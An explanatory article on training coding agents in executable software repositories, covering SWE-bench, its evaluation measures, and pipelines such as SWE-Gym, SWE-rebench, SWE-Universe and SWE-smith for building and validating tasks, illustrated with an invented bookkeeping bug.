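# Reinforcement learning of coding agents inside executable software repositories

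## Background on tasks, agents and rewards

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools, usually a command line and a file editor, that let it change a software project. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training updates the model's weights to make better-scoring behaviour more likely. Open research projects began to combine the two in 2025. They place the agent in a working copy of a real repository (the shared folder that holds a project's code, tests and history), ask it to fix a reported bug, and run the project's tests on the result.

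Not all of the best-known projects in this area carried out that whole programme. Several trained a model to imitate a stronger model's successful repairs, and one used reinforcement learning without running any code during training.

### One bug report from issue to reward

Take an invented Python library for bookkeeping. Its function `parse_amount` turns a text such as "3.50" into a number of cents:

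```python
def parse_amount(text):
    whole, cents = text.split(".")
    sign = -1 if int(whole) < 0 else 1
    return sign * (abs(int(whole)) * 100 + int(cents))
```

A user opens an issue, GitHub's name for a public bug report or feature request: "`parse_amount("-0.50")` returns 50, I expected -50. With -3.50 it works." The bug occurs because Python converts "-0" to 0, which drops the minus sign before the function checks for it. A developer rewrites the line to check for the sign in the text, adds a test for "-0.50", and submits both as a pull request (a proposed change), which the maintainers merge.

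This history supplies a training problem, or task instance, with three parts: a problem statement (the issue), the repository at a fixed commit (the saved state of the code just before the fix), and tests that check the result. The developer's code change is the gold patch, which the agent does not see. Whoever builds the task also creates the executable environment, a container image with the library and its dependencies installed. A container image is a packaged file system that starts in the same state on any machine.

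The agent works in a container started from the image. A program called a scaffold, or harness, sends the model the issue and a description of the tools, executes each tool call, adds the output to the text the model reads next, and stops the run when it reaches a limit. *DeepSWE* (Together AI and the Agentica team, 2025) gives the model four tools, which run shell commands, search the code, view and edit files, and declare the work finished. The agents in *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) typically locate the faulty code and write a script that reproduces the bug before they edit the source and check the fix.

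An attempt at the bookkeeping bug might go as follows. The agent searches for `parse_amount`, opens the file, and runs a short script that prints 50, which confirms the report. It changes the sign check to `text.startswith("-")`, and the script now prints -50. Then it runs the library's existing tests, and one fails because the amount " -3.50" starts with a space instead of a minus sign and comes out as 350. The agent adds code to strip the spaces, runs the tests again, and calls the finish tool. The trajectory (or rollout) is the record of the model's outputs, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The submitted patch is the difference between the files at the start and at the end.

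The scoring script then adds the developer's new test, which was hidden from the agent, and runs it with older tests. The test for "-0.50" is a Fail-to-Pass test, meaning it fails before the correct fix and passes after it. The test with the leading space is a Pass-to-Pass test, which must pass both before and after the fix and catches damage to things that used to work. The test-based reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise. An agent that stopped after its first edit would have fixed the problem the user reported but still received a reward of 0.

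### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

The task format comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which drew its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. It kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, then ran the tests before and after each change. It removed those that failed to install or run, and those without at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it (a Fail-to-Pass test). This left 2,294 tasks. A system receives the issue and the codebase and returns a patch. It resolves the task if the patch applies and all the associated tests pass, even if the patch differs from the developer's. When the benchmark appeared, the best model tested with ordinary file retrieval, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

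Most later agents report results on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of 500 tasks. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. A task was excluded if any of its three reviewers objected severely to a vague issue text or to Fail-to-Pass tests that would reject valid solutions. This screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 come from those that remained. The set still has faults, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

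The usual measure is Pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt. Because a single run depends partly on luck, Together AI averaged Pass@1 over 16 runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves, and Best@k is the share solved by the attempt that a selector picks from k. Papers do not always distinguish these measures. The Meta-led *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) generated 500 patches for each issue, ranked them with the help of model-written tests, submitted the top one, and reported the result as pass@1. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) more accurately lists the same result as Best@500.

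### Why repositories are harder than contest problems

Before these projects, researchers who used test results as a reward for code mostly worked on programming contests because, according to Wei and colleagues, contest code is self-contained and easy to run. The model writes one short program, and a script feeds it inputs and compares the outputs. In their survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) class both short programs and repository issues as executable problems, but judge that feedback takes few resources to obtain for short programs and many for repository issues.

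One difficulty is the size of the codebase. A SWE-bench codebase has on average 3,010 non-test files and 438,000 non-test lines, while the gold patch edits 1.7 files and about 33 lines. The issue, which is about 195 words long, rarely says where the change belongs. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty came from finding the right files. When they gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the developers had edited, its score rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. Finding the right files therefore mattered, but most of the difficulty remained even when the model had them.

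A repository also needs its dependencies, the other packages that its code calls, in versions that fit the commit. If the installation is broken, the tests fail whatever the agent does, so the reward doesn't reflect the quality of its code. An issue from several years ago may need packages that are now rarely used. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) spent roughly 200 person-hours configuring environments for 2,438 tasks.

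Attempts can also be long, and an early mistake can use up the rest of the run. The successful trajectories that Pan and colleagues collected from stronger models averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The model trained by Yang and colleagues took an average of 24.9 steps on the tasks it solved, out of the 75 its scaffold allowed.

The agent receives a single reward after all these steps. In the bookkeeping example, a reward of 1 does not show whether the search, the reproduction script or the second test run was responsible for the success, and an agent that opened ten irrelevant files before writing the same patch would also get 1. A reward of 0 is no more informative, because an agent that overlooked a leading space gets the same reward as one that never found the function.

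### Three ways of learning from attempts

In distillation, a stronger model attempts the tasks, and the trainers use its trajectories as examples for a weaker model, the student. Supervised training makes the student more likely to produce, at each point in a trajectory, what the stronger model produced there. The student can learn how a competent agent responds to a failing test, but it gets no feedback on the mistakes it would have made itself.

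Rejection sampling fine-tuning adds a filter to supervised training. The trainers run the tests on every attempt, discard the failures, and train on the rest. The attempts can come from the model being trained or from another model, so the method often overlaps with distillation. Yang and colleagues combined the two. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet 17,906 times on 8,686 tasks, kept the 36% of attempts that passed, and discarded the other 11,000 or more. They then limited each task to three trajectories, because repeated easy successes made the student model worse. This left 5,016 examples for fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model from Alibaba.

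A model can also train on its own successes, without a stronger model to supply them. Pan and colleagues tried this with mixed results. They collected 868 successful trajectories from their fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, added 491 from stronger models, and retrained the base model on the combined set. The score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. With a different scaffold that prescribes more of the workflow, two rounds of training on its own successes raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 7.0% to 10.0%, but the 32-billion-parameter model improved only from 19.0% to 19.7%. The researchers suspected that a more advanced training algorithm or a stronger base model would do better.

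Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts. The model in training, called the policy, attempts a task several times, and the update makes its actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. The updated policy then makes new attempts, so the training data change as the model changes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which SWE-RL and DeepSWE both build on, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is how much better or worse it did than the group.

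Suppose the policy tries to fix the bookkeeping bug eight times. In five attempts, it stops after the first edit and earns 0. In the other three, it runs the existing tests, notices the leading space and earns 1. Rejection sampling fine-tuning would train only on the three successes. Reinforcement learning also makes the behavior in the five failures less likely, and over many tasks the policy should learn to run existing tests more often, even though nobody demonstrated it. However, the policy must sometimes succeed on its own, because if all eight attempts earn 0, there are no differences in reward to learn from.

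Some evidence suggests that the choice of training method matters. Wei and colleagues trained two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from the same collection of pull requests. When given the files to repair, the copy trained by reinforcement learning fixed 34.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified in a single try, while the copy trained by supervised learning fixed 29.6%. But Llama itself generated the supervised examples, so we can't infer from this result how reinforcement learning compares with distillation from a much stronger model.

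### The five projects side by side

The table covers the method behind each project's main result. If a project's reward entry mentions a filter, the project used tests only to select trajectories for supervised training.

| Project | Source of tasks | Training method | What computed the reward | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, December 2024 (Pan and colleagues) | Real GitHub issues from 11 Python repositories | Rejection sampling fine-tuning on 491 trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Repository tests, as a filter | OpenHands |
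| SWE-RL, February 2025 (Wei and colleagues) | GitHub pull requests with linked issues | Reinforcement learning with GRPO | Text similarity to the gold patch; no code run | Agentless Mini |
| R2E-Gym, April 2025 (Jain and colleagues) | Commits, with problem statements written by a model | Rejection sampling fine-tuning on 3,321 trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Existing or generated tests, as a filter | Minimal scaffold built on OpenHands |
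| SWE-smith, April 2025 (Yang and colleagues) | Bugs injected into 128 Python repositories | Rejection sampling fine-tuning on 5,016 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Repository tests, as a filter | SWE-agent |
| DeepSWE, July 2025 (Together AI) | About 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym | Reinforcement learning only, with a modified GRPO | Fail-to-Pass and Pass-to-Pass tests, 1 or 0 | R2E-Gym scaffold with four tools |

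Only SWE-RL and DeepSWE used reinforcement learning for their main results, and only DeepSWE trained an agent that had tools and a reward based on tests. The SWE-RL model trained without a container. It received the issue and the full text of the relevant files, and wrote its edits in a single response. Yang and colleagues say they did not try reinforcement learning, partly because they lacked the computing budget, and Pan and colleagues list large-scale reinforcement learning as future work.

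This distinction is easy to miss because an environment built for reinforcement learning works just as well for filtering examples. Masud and colleagues, for instance, group SWE-Gym and DeepSWE as systems centred on test-based correctness. Both get their signal from tests, but SWE-Gym used it to select examples for imitation, while DeepSWE used it as the reward for reinforcement learning.

The scaffolds in the last column also differ. OpenHands and SWE-agent let the model choose the order of the steps, whereas Agentless Mini is a pipeline with predetermined stages. These design choices affect both the score and what the model learns. The models also had different scores before this training. The Qwen 2.5 Coder model behind SWE-Gym solved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and the newer Qwen3-32B behind DeepSWE solved about 23%, so a difference between two final scores cannot be attributed to the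 training method alone. Later work has surpassed the 2025 scores. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified for its Scale-SWE agent, compared with 40.2% for the SWE-smith model.

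## Building executable tasks from real GitHub changes

Every project in the table except SWE-RL needed repositories that install and tests that run. GitHub holds millions of merged pull requests, but a pull request records only a change to some files. To turn one into a task instance, someone must work out which Python version, system libraries and packages the code needed at that commit, and then show that the tests distinguish the broken code from the fixed code. SWE-Gym relied on manual work for much of this in 2024. By early 2026, several groups were using language-model agents to do this work and producing tens or hundreds of thousands of tasks.

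### SWE-Gym's pipeline

Pan and colleagues began by searching for established Python projects. A repository qualified if it dated from before July 2022 and had more than 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), more than 500 pull requests, 100 contributors and at least 300 lines of code. The team ran SWE-bench's extraction script on the 358 repositories that qualified and obtained 64,689 candidate tasks. The team had not yet run any of the code, so a candidate might not install, and its tests might not detect the bug.

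From here on, the team worked on only 11 repositories, each with many candidates. They grouped the candidates by project version, read from files such as `pyproject.toml` or from release tags. Candidates from the same version usually need the same packages, so grouping avoids repeated setup. The team then configured the dependencies by hand, using the project's requirements files, documentation and continuous integration scripts as they stood when the user opened the issue. Finally, a validation script ran the tests on the original code and again with the gold patch applied, and kept the candidate if the patch made more tests pass.

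This left 2,438 tasks. The work took about 200 hours of the researchers' time and 10,000 CPU core hours, and the container images take up 6 TB, or about 2.5 GB per task. The team never tried to install the other 347 repositories, so 2,438 out of 64,689 candidates (4%) is not the share that survives validation.

The collection is also uneven because it draws on few repositories. Nearly a third of the tasks come from pandas, a data-analysis library. The fixes average about 70 edited lines, compared with 33 in SWE-bench.

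### Why installation is the bottleneck

A script extracted all 64,689 candidates, but the manual work took about 18 hours per repository. At that rate, all 358 repositories would have taken about 6,500 hours.

Python has no universal installation method, and old code often breaks with new packages. Suppose the bookkeeping library from the earlier example relies on a date-handling package, and its requirements file gives no version number. Anyone who installs the library today gets the package's newest release, in which a function the library imports has been renamed. Every test stops with an import error, with or without the gold patch, so the candidate fails validation even though the issue, the fix and the tests are sound. To repair the installation, someone has to find a release from the right period, which may need an older version of Python or a system library that the base image lacks.

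Work remains even after a successful installation. *SWE-World* (2026) points out that each repository has its own installation procedure and version constraints, and that large-scale training has to store, distribute and start many images.

### What SWE-Gym's tasks gave

Training on the 491 trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 1.8% to 10.6%.

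Training made some basic failures less common. The 32-billion-parameter model got stuck repeating the same action in 29.4% of the benchmark's tasks before training and 23.8% afterwards. The 14-billion-parameter model left the code unchanged in 44.9% of its attempts before training and 14.5% afterwards.

The 491 trajectories came from 294 tasks. When Pan and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the trajectories, the score kept rising, and they concluded that they were limited more by the budget for collecting trajectories than by the supply of tasks. This experiment therefore did not show a need for more tasks, but the need is clearer for reinforcement learning, which gets no signal from tasks that the policy always solves or always fails. The researchers named automatic construction of environments as a critical next step.

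### Language models take over the installation

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) replaced the manual step with a fixed sequence of language model calls. It started from about 450,000 pull requests with linked issues and kept those that resolved a single issue, changed both tests and other code, and touched at most 15 files. That left about 153,400 candidates, all in Python.

For each project version, the pipeline takes the most recent commit, since later commits often include fixes to the installation. A language model finds and reads files that may contain installation instructions, such as the README, then writes an installation recipe. A program runs the recipe, and if something fails, the model gets the error log and revises the recipe. The final image comes with a list of the exact package versions so that others can rebuild it.

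A candidate counts as a valid task only if at least one test in its pull request fails before the fix and all the pull request's tests pass after it. The pipeline found a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories and produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 of those repositories.

The team had also tried an interactive agent, which types installation commands into a container and reacts to each result. It sometimes did better, but it needed so much more computing that they kept the fixed sequence. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) extended the pipeline to 20 programming languages and switched to an interactive agent. It compared the two methods on 103 tasks that already had a correct setup written by people. An automatic setup counted as a success only if it produced exactly the same Fail-to-Pass tests as the human one. On a single try with the same underlying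 model, the fixed sequence succeeded on 12.1% of the tasks and the best agent configuration on 27.1%. Given ten tries, the fixed sequence reached 15.7% and the agent 62.7%.

In the full run, the agent still got only one try per repository, to limit the cost. It set up the snapshot for the newest task, and the pipeline reused that setup for all the repository's other tasks. For C and C++ projects, the agent adds a command that recompiles the program after each patch, because the tests would otherwise run the old version.

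The pipeline then runs the project's full test suite before and after the fix. It keeps a task if at least one test goes from failing to passing, three language models all judge the issue clear enough to work from, and three repeated runs give identical results. The repeated runs remove tasks whose tests pass or fail by chance.

The final set has 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories, filtered from 583,809 candidates. Python and Go each supply about a fifth of the tasks. Model calls to install 21,692 repositories cost only about $1,900, but validation also required about 26,400 job-hours of image building. The team did not run reinforcement learning on the tasks, so the paper doesn't show how well they work for that purpose.

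### Agents that also write the test script

In SWE-rebench V2, the agent installs the project and the developers' own tests check whether the fix works. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also have the agent write the script that judges the fix. Their pipeline, built mostly at Alibaba's Qwen team, splits each pull request into a test patch and a fix patch and applies the test patch to the repository. A building agent then installs the project and writes the script, `evaluation.sh`. The script can run the developers' tests or, if there is no simple way to run those, new tests that the agent writes. Its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, is zero if the fix passes.

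The agent has a command that applies the developers' fix and another that removes it, so it can check its own work. When the agent submits a script, the pipeline checks that the script fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. If it doesn't, the agent gets the result and tries again, within a limit such as 100 turns. On a held-out set of pull requests, this loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

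However, a script can satisfy this rule without testing anything. For the bookkeeping bug, it could search the source file for `text.startswith("-")`, which appears only in the fixed version. As a reward, such a script would give 0 to a correct fix written differently and 1 to broken code that contains the string. Chen and colleagues therefore have a language model inspect every script and reject those that only match text. On a test set of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced scripts that separated the two versions in 85.0% of cases, but this fell to 77.8% after the team removed scripts that took a shortcut.

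For the main run, the team trained its own cheaper builder model and applied it to about a million pull requests, succeeding on 75.9% of them. Another 90,571 tasks from pull requests with no linked issue brought the collection to 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. Python accounts for a quarter of the tasks, followed by JavaScript/TypeScript, Go, Java and Rust.

Unlike the other automated projects here, this one also reports reinforcement learning on its tasks. With the script's result as the reward, Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. This shows that automatically built tasks can supply a usable reward, though the evidence is a single training curve with no comparison run on other tasks.

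*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents. One looks for installation instructions, one writes the container image recipe, one writes the evaluation script, and one reads the test logs and sends errors back to the agent that caused them. The resulting collection, OpenSWE, holds 45,320 Python tasks from about 12,800 repositories. In a valid task, the evaluation script fails when only the tests are added and passes with the full fix. The log-reading agent must also confirm that the tests ran and that the script doesn't contain a hard-coded exit code.

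Building OpenSWE cost $891,000, or about $20 per finished task, and took 64 machines roughly two weeks. The team spent another $576,000 on collecting and selecting trajectories. They had GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, attempt each task four times, and kept successful trajectories from tasks it solved only once or twice. As in SWE-Gym, they used these for distillation. Supervised training on about 13,000 of them brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The same model reached 50.2% when trained on trajectories from SWE-rebench tasks. But the OpenSWE pool has more than twice as many tasks, so its advantage may come from quantity as well as quality.

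Scale-SWE, the pipeline in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, uses three agents: one builds the environment, one writes tests and one writes the problem statement. To save work, the pipeline builds separate environments for at most ten pull requests per repository. It tries each of the others in the environment of the pull request with the nearest number, and discards it if its tests fail there. The pipeline keeps a task if, on the original code, the Fail-to-Pass tests fail and the Pass-to-Pass tests pass, and if all of them pass after the gold patch is applied.

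A language model first selected about a million pull requests from six million. These yielded about 100,000 Python tasks from 5,200 repositories, although Fu and colleagues count only 20,200 of the tasks as openly released. Four doctoral students checked a random sample of 100 tasks and judged 94 valid.

The Scale-SWE team reports that training on its tasks raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 22.0% to 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified. This gain also came from distillation. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, attempted 25,000 of the tasks five times each, and the student trained on the 71,498 successful trajectories. The teacher scores 73.1% on the same benchmark, 9.1 points above the student.

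### How many candidates survive

| Pipeline | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Validation rule | Share of candidates that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (Pan and colleagues) | 2,438 | 11 | Python | Gold patch makes more tests pass | Unknown; the team tried 11 of 358 repositories |
| SWE-rebench (Badertdinov and colleagues) | 21,336 | 3,468 | Python | At least one of the pull request's tests fails before the fix; all pass after it | 14% of 153,400 |
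| SWE-rebench V2 (Badertdinov and colleagues) | 32,079 | 3,617 | 20 | At least one Fail-to-Pass test in the full suite; clear issue; same result in three runs | 5.5% of 583,809 |
| SWE-Universe (Chen and colleagues) | 807,693 | 52,960 | Seven main language groups and others | Script fails on buggy code, passes on fixed code, and executes the code | 75.9% of about 1 million |
| OpenSWE (Fu and colleagues) | 45,320 | About 12,800 | Python | Script fails with only the tests added, passes with the fix; an agent checks the logs | 7.9% of 572,114 |
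| Scale-SWE (*Immersion in the GitHub Universe*) | About 100,000 | About 5,200 | Python | Fail-to-Pass tests fail and Pass-to-Pass tests pass before the fix; all pass after it | About 10% of 1 million |

The percentages in the last column can't be used to rank the pipelines, because each team defined candidates differently. They also reflect how much setup work each team chose to do. In SWE-rebench V2, one failed installation attempt removes every task from that repository, and only about a fifth of the repositories passed. SWE-Universe prepares each pull request separately and lets the agent retry.

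OpenSWE also prepares pull requests individually and lets its agents write new tests, yet it kept only 7.9% of the pull requests. The builder model explains little of this low yield. On the 320 test pull requests of Chen and colleagues, OpenSWE's builder model, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded on 54%, and SWE-Universe's builder succeeded on 78%. Differences in the candidate pull requests, or in how strictly each pipeline checked the finished tasks, may explain more.

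An environment that passes validation can fail later. When Fu and colleagues ran the original SWE-rebench tasks on their own machines, the gold patch no longer passed for some tasks, so they had to reduce the collection from about 21,300 tasks to 18,800. Validation also does not guarantee that the tests match what the issue asks for, according to *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026).

### Keeping the benchmark out of the training tasks

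A pipeline that searches GitHub widely will also find the pull requests behind SWE-bench Verified. If these enter the training set, the model can score well on the benchmark by reproducing memorized fixes. Removing this overlap is called decontamination.

The stricter way to keep benchmark tasks out of training data is to exclude whole repositories. SWE-Gym took no tasks from SWE-bench's repositories, and Scale-SWE dropped every pull request from a repository that appears in SWE-bench Verified. Fu and colleagues instead removed the individual tasks that appear in the benchmark, and Chen and colleagues removed pull requests that overlap with known benchmarks. These narrower rules allow other issues from the same projects to stay in the training set. The model never trains on a benchmark task, but it may learn how a benchmark project's code is organized and how its maintainers usually fix issues,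 so its score may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar project.

Neither method can undo a base model's earlier exposure to benchmark tasks. SWE-bench has been public since late 2023, and its issues and fixes are older still, so they may be in the pretraining data of later models. The original SWE-rebench therefore uses its pipeline to keep collecting new tasks for evaluation. It compares models' results on such tasks with their results on SWE-bench Verified and concludes that contamination might have inflated some models' benchmark scores.

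### What the selection leaves out

Every pipeline here selects for changes that a machine can install and test, and these are a small part of software development. In SWE-rebench V2, 71% of the 29.5 million pull requests drop out because they include no tests. Only 2.7% of the original pull requests have both tests and a linked issue, and about one in 920 becomes a finished task.

Requiring automatic installation excludes some kinds of software. SWE-rebench V2 puts each project in a single container, so it cannot cover systems that need several services, an external database or a message queue. Some projects fail because they need a password or a private package source. Scale-SWE instructs its filtering model to reject deep-learning projects that need GPUs and programs that mainly pass requests to an outside service. C and C++ projects are the hardest to build. SWE-Universe's builder succeeded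 on 57.5% of the C and C++ pull requests in its test set, compared with 85.4% for Python.

SWE-rebench also limits the size of changes, accepting at most 15 modified files, and SWE-Universe removes pull requests that change too many files or lines. Large redesigns are therefore rare in the training data. Changes with benefits that tests seldom measure, such as readability, are also rare. An agent trained on these tasks mostly practises self-contained fixes in well-tested projects that run on one machine. SWE-bench Verified selects its tasks in much the same way, so a higher score there doesn't show whether the agent has improved at the kinds of work excluded from both.

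Some teams recover part of the excluded material by having a language model write the missing test or problem statement. Scale-SWE's agent writes a Fail-to-Pass test when the developers did not supply one. Badertdinov and colleagues released more than 120,000 additional tasks from pull requests without a linked issue. A model wrote each problem statement from the pull request's description and patch, so the statement can give away the answer. In a check of 509 such statements, 23.0% revealed some implementation detail, and 2.4% explicitly revealed the solution. The team therefore recommends these tasks as a larger but less reliable supplement to the main collection.

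## Generating tasks from commits and injected bugs

Pull requests with both tests and a linked issue are scarce, so two projects published in April 2025 created tasks without relying on them. R2E-Gym starts from ordinary commits and uses a language model to write any missing tests or issue description. SWE-smith deliberately adds bugs to working code. Both projects used their tasks for distillation. In December 2025, a third project used reinforcement learning to train one model both to create bugs and to repair them.

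### R2E-Gym's tasks from commits

Jain and colleagues call their recipe SWEGEN. They searched GitHub for Python repositories with many commits, then used fixed rules and a language model to pick commits with interesting code changes. Installing the code still took some manual work, because the team had to search for package versions that suited each commit.

A commit supplies the code before and after a change. The pipeline looks for Fail-to-Pass tests among the commit's own tests, or generates new tests if the commit has none.

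A language model then writes the problem statement from the solution, a technique called back-translation. Suppose the developer of the bookkeeping library had fixed the "-0.50" bug in a commit labelled "fix sign", and nobody had opened an issue. A model that saw only the code change might write that `parse_amount` handles signs incorrectly, which gives an agent little information. Jain and colleagues found that statements written this way were often too generic. They noticed that people's bug reports often contain a failing test or an error trace, so they added the Fail-to-Pass tests to the model's prompt. The model can then write that `parse_amount("-0.50")` returns 50 instead of -50.

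The recipe produced 8,135 tasks, more than 2.5 times as many as the team could collect from GitHub issues. Removing every repository that also appears in SWE-bench left 4,578 tasks from only ten repositories.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 2,048 of these tasks at least once, producing the 3,321 trajectories used for distillation. After fine-tuning on them, the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 Coder solved 19.0%, 26.8% and 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified. All three scored higher than when trained on SWE-Gym's trajectories, the largest by 13.8 points. But R2E-Gym had almost seven times as many trajectories and used a different scaffold, so the tasks may explain only part of the gain.

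The 14-billion-parameter model improved little after about 800 trajectories, while the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was still improving at 3,200, though more slowly. Removing the teacher's reasoning before each action from the trajectories lowered the largest model's score from 34.4% to 30.4%.

### SWE-smith's one environment per repository

SWE-bench and its successors find a task first and then try to build an environment for it. Yang and colleagues build the environment first, installing the latest version of a repository once, and then create hundreds of bugs in it. All the tasks from a repository share one container image, and nobody has to work out how to install an old version.

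The team started from the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages, kept those with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, and excluded SWE-bench's 12 repositories. An agent installed each project and ran its tests, at an average cost of $0.72. One researcher then read the agent's trajectory, extracted the working commands, and checked that more than 80% of the existing tests passed. He gave up on 17 repositories and finished 128. The manual work for the whole dataset took about 20 hours, a tenth of what SWE-Gym needed.

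The team used several strategies to create bugs:

- A language model receives a working function and inserts a subtle logical error ("LM Modify").
- A language model sees only a function's header and description, and writes the body again ("LM Rewrite"). Nobody asks it for a bug, so any bug is an honest mistake.
- A program converts a function into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its parts, and applies one of 13 edits, such as removing a loop or changing an operator.
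- A program merges several bugs from the same file or folder, so that the repair needs several edits.
- A language model undoes a real pull request in the current code ("PR Mirror").

The last strategy needs a model because applying the old patch in reverse usually fails when later changes have moved the surrounding code. To test the strategy, the team tried to recreate 100 SWE-bench tasks from Django, a web framework. They succeeded with 92, and in 84 of those the recreated bug broke exactly the same tests as the original.

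A script then applies each candidate bug to the repository, runs the tests, and keeps the bug only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. It discards bugs that make the tests run for more than two minutes. The broken tests become the task's Fail-to-Pass tests, and the tests that still pass become its Pass-to-Pass tests. The gold patch undoes the change that introduced the bug.

The table shows the results for 100,074 candidates. The cost per task is the cost per candidate divided by the share that passed the check.

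| Strategy | Share that break a test | Tasks | Cost per candidate | Cost per task | Median Fail-to-Pass tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model modifies a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ | 0.7¢ | 4 |
| Model rewrites a function | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ | 11.2¢ | 4 |
| Syntax-tree edit | 40.2% | 15,641 | 0¢ | 0¢ | 7 |
| Combined bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | 0¢ | 0¢ | 15 |
| Reversed pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ | 16.4¢ | 3 |
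| All | 50.1% | 50,137 | about 1¢ | about 2¢ | 6 |

A candidate fails the check if no test covers the changed code or if the change doesn't break anything. Inverting an if/else block broke a test about half the time, but reordering the methods in a class did so only 1.9% of the time, since the order rarely matters. Combined bugs almost always pass the check because they are made from bugs that had already passed it.

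The 50,137 tasks take up 295 GB, compared with 6 TB for SWE-Gym's 2,438. Yang and colleagues give the total cost as $1,360, of which $1,000 went on creating bugs, $160 on installation and $200 on writing issues. However, the $200 covered issues for only 10,000 bugs. At the average price of 2.54 cents per issue, writing issues for the whole collection would cost about $1,270. The total would then be roughly $2,400, or about 5 cents per task, compared with about $20 per task for OpenSWE.

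Injected bugs also affect code that past bug fixes seldom touch. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Flask, another web framework. SWE-bench had obtained 11 tasks from Flask's 2,434 pull requests with an estimated 38 hours of work. Asking a model to modify functions produced 267 tasks in less than an hour, for $2.47. The SWE-bench tasks break 15 of 207 tests (7%), and the injected bugs break 422 of 474 (89%). Developers write most tests to protect code that already works, and they rarely merge a change that breaks one, so a project's history contains few commits on which those tests fail.

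### From an injected bug to an issue

After the repairs in the earlier example, the bookkeeping library's function looks like this:

```python
def parse_amount(text):
    text = text.strip()
    whole, cents = text.split(".")
    sign = -1 if text.startswith("-") else 1
    return sign * (abs(int(whole)) * 100 + int(cents))
```

Suppose the library tests the function on "3.50", "2.00", "-0.50" and " -3.50". A syntax-tree edit might swap the two sides of the plus sign in the last line. The sum stays the same, all four tests pass, and the script discards the candidate. Another edit changes the plus to a minus:

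```python
    return sign * (abs(int(whole)) * 100 - int(cents))
```

Now "3.50" gives 250 instead of 350, and the tests for "-0.50" and " -3.50" fail as well. The test for "2.00" still passes, because subtracting zero cents gives the same result as adding it. So the candidate becomes a task with three Fail-to-Pass tests, and its gold patch changes the minus back to a plus.

A language model then writes the issue. It receives the bug, the code of one randomly chosen Fail-to-Pass test, the output of the failing tests, and a real issue from SWE-bench Verified as a model of style. The prompt tells it to describe how to reproduce the problem without explaining the cause or naming the test. For this bug, it might write:

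> **Wrong result for amounts with cents**
>
> I'm importing prices from a text file and some come out wrong. `parse_amount("3.50")` gives me 250, but it should be 350. Whole amounts like "2.00" are fine.

The original bookkeeping task hid the developer's test for "-0.50" from the agent. SWE-smith instead leaves the failing tests in the repository, so an agent that runs the whole test suite sees at once what is broken. Yang and colleagues consider SWE-smith's tasks unsuitable for evaluation partly for this reason.

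The wording of the issue may also affect what a model learns. Yang and colleagues took 600 reversed pull requests and described each in four ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and for each type of description they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder on 259 successful trajectories. The resulting models scored 6.4% on SWE-bench Verified with fixed templates, 7.3% with the code and output of a failing test, 7.7% with model-written issues and 7.8% with the original issues. These scores are too close to rank, given margins of error of 1.5 to 1.9 points.

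The models' behavior differed much more. The model trained on model-written issues tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, compared with 127 for the one trained on test code. The latter's teacher had received a failing test with each task, so it didn't need to write a reproduction script, and the student learned to skip that step even on tasks that came without a test.

### Whether synthetic tasks teach as well as real ones

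A synthetic task may have a model-written issue, generated tests, an artificial bug, or a combination of these. The available experiments differ in which of these parts they test.

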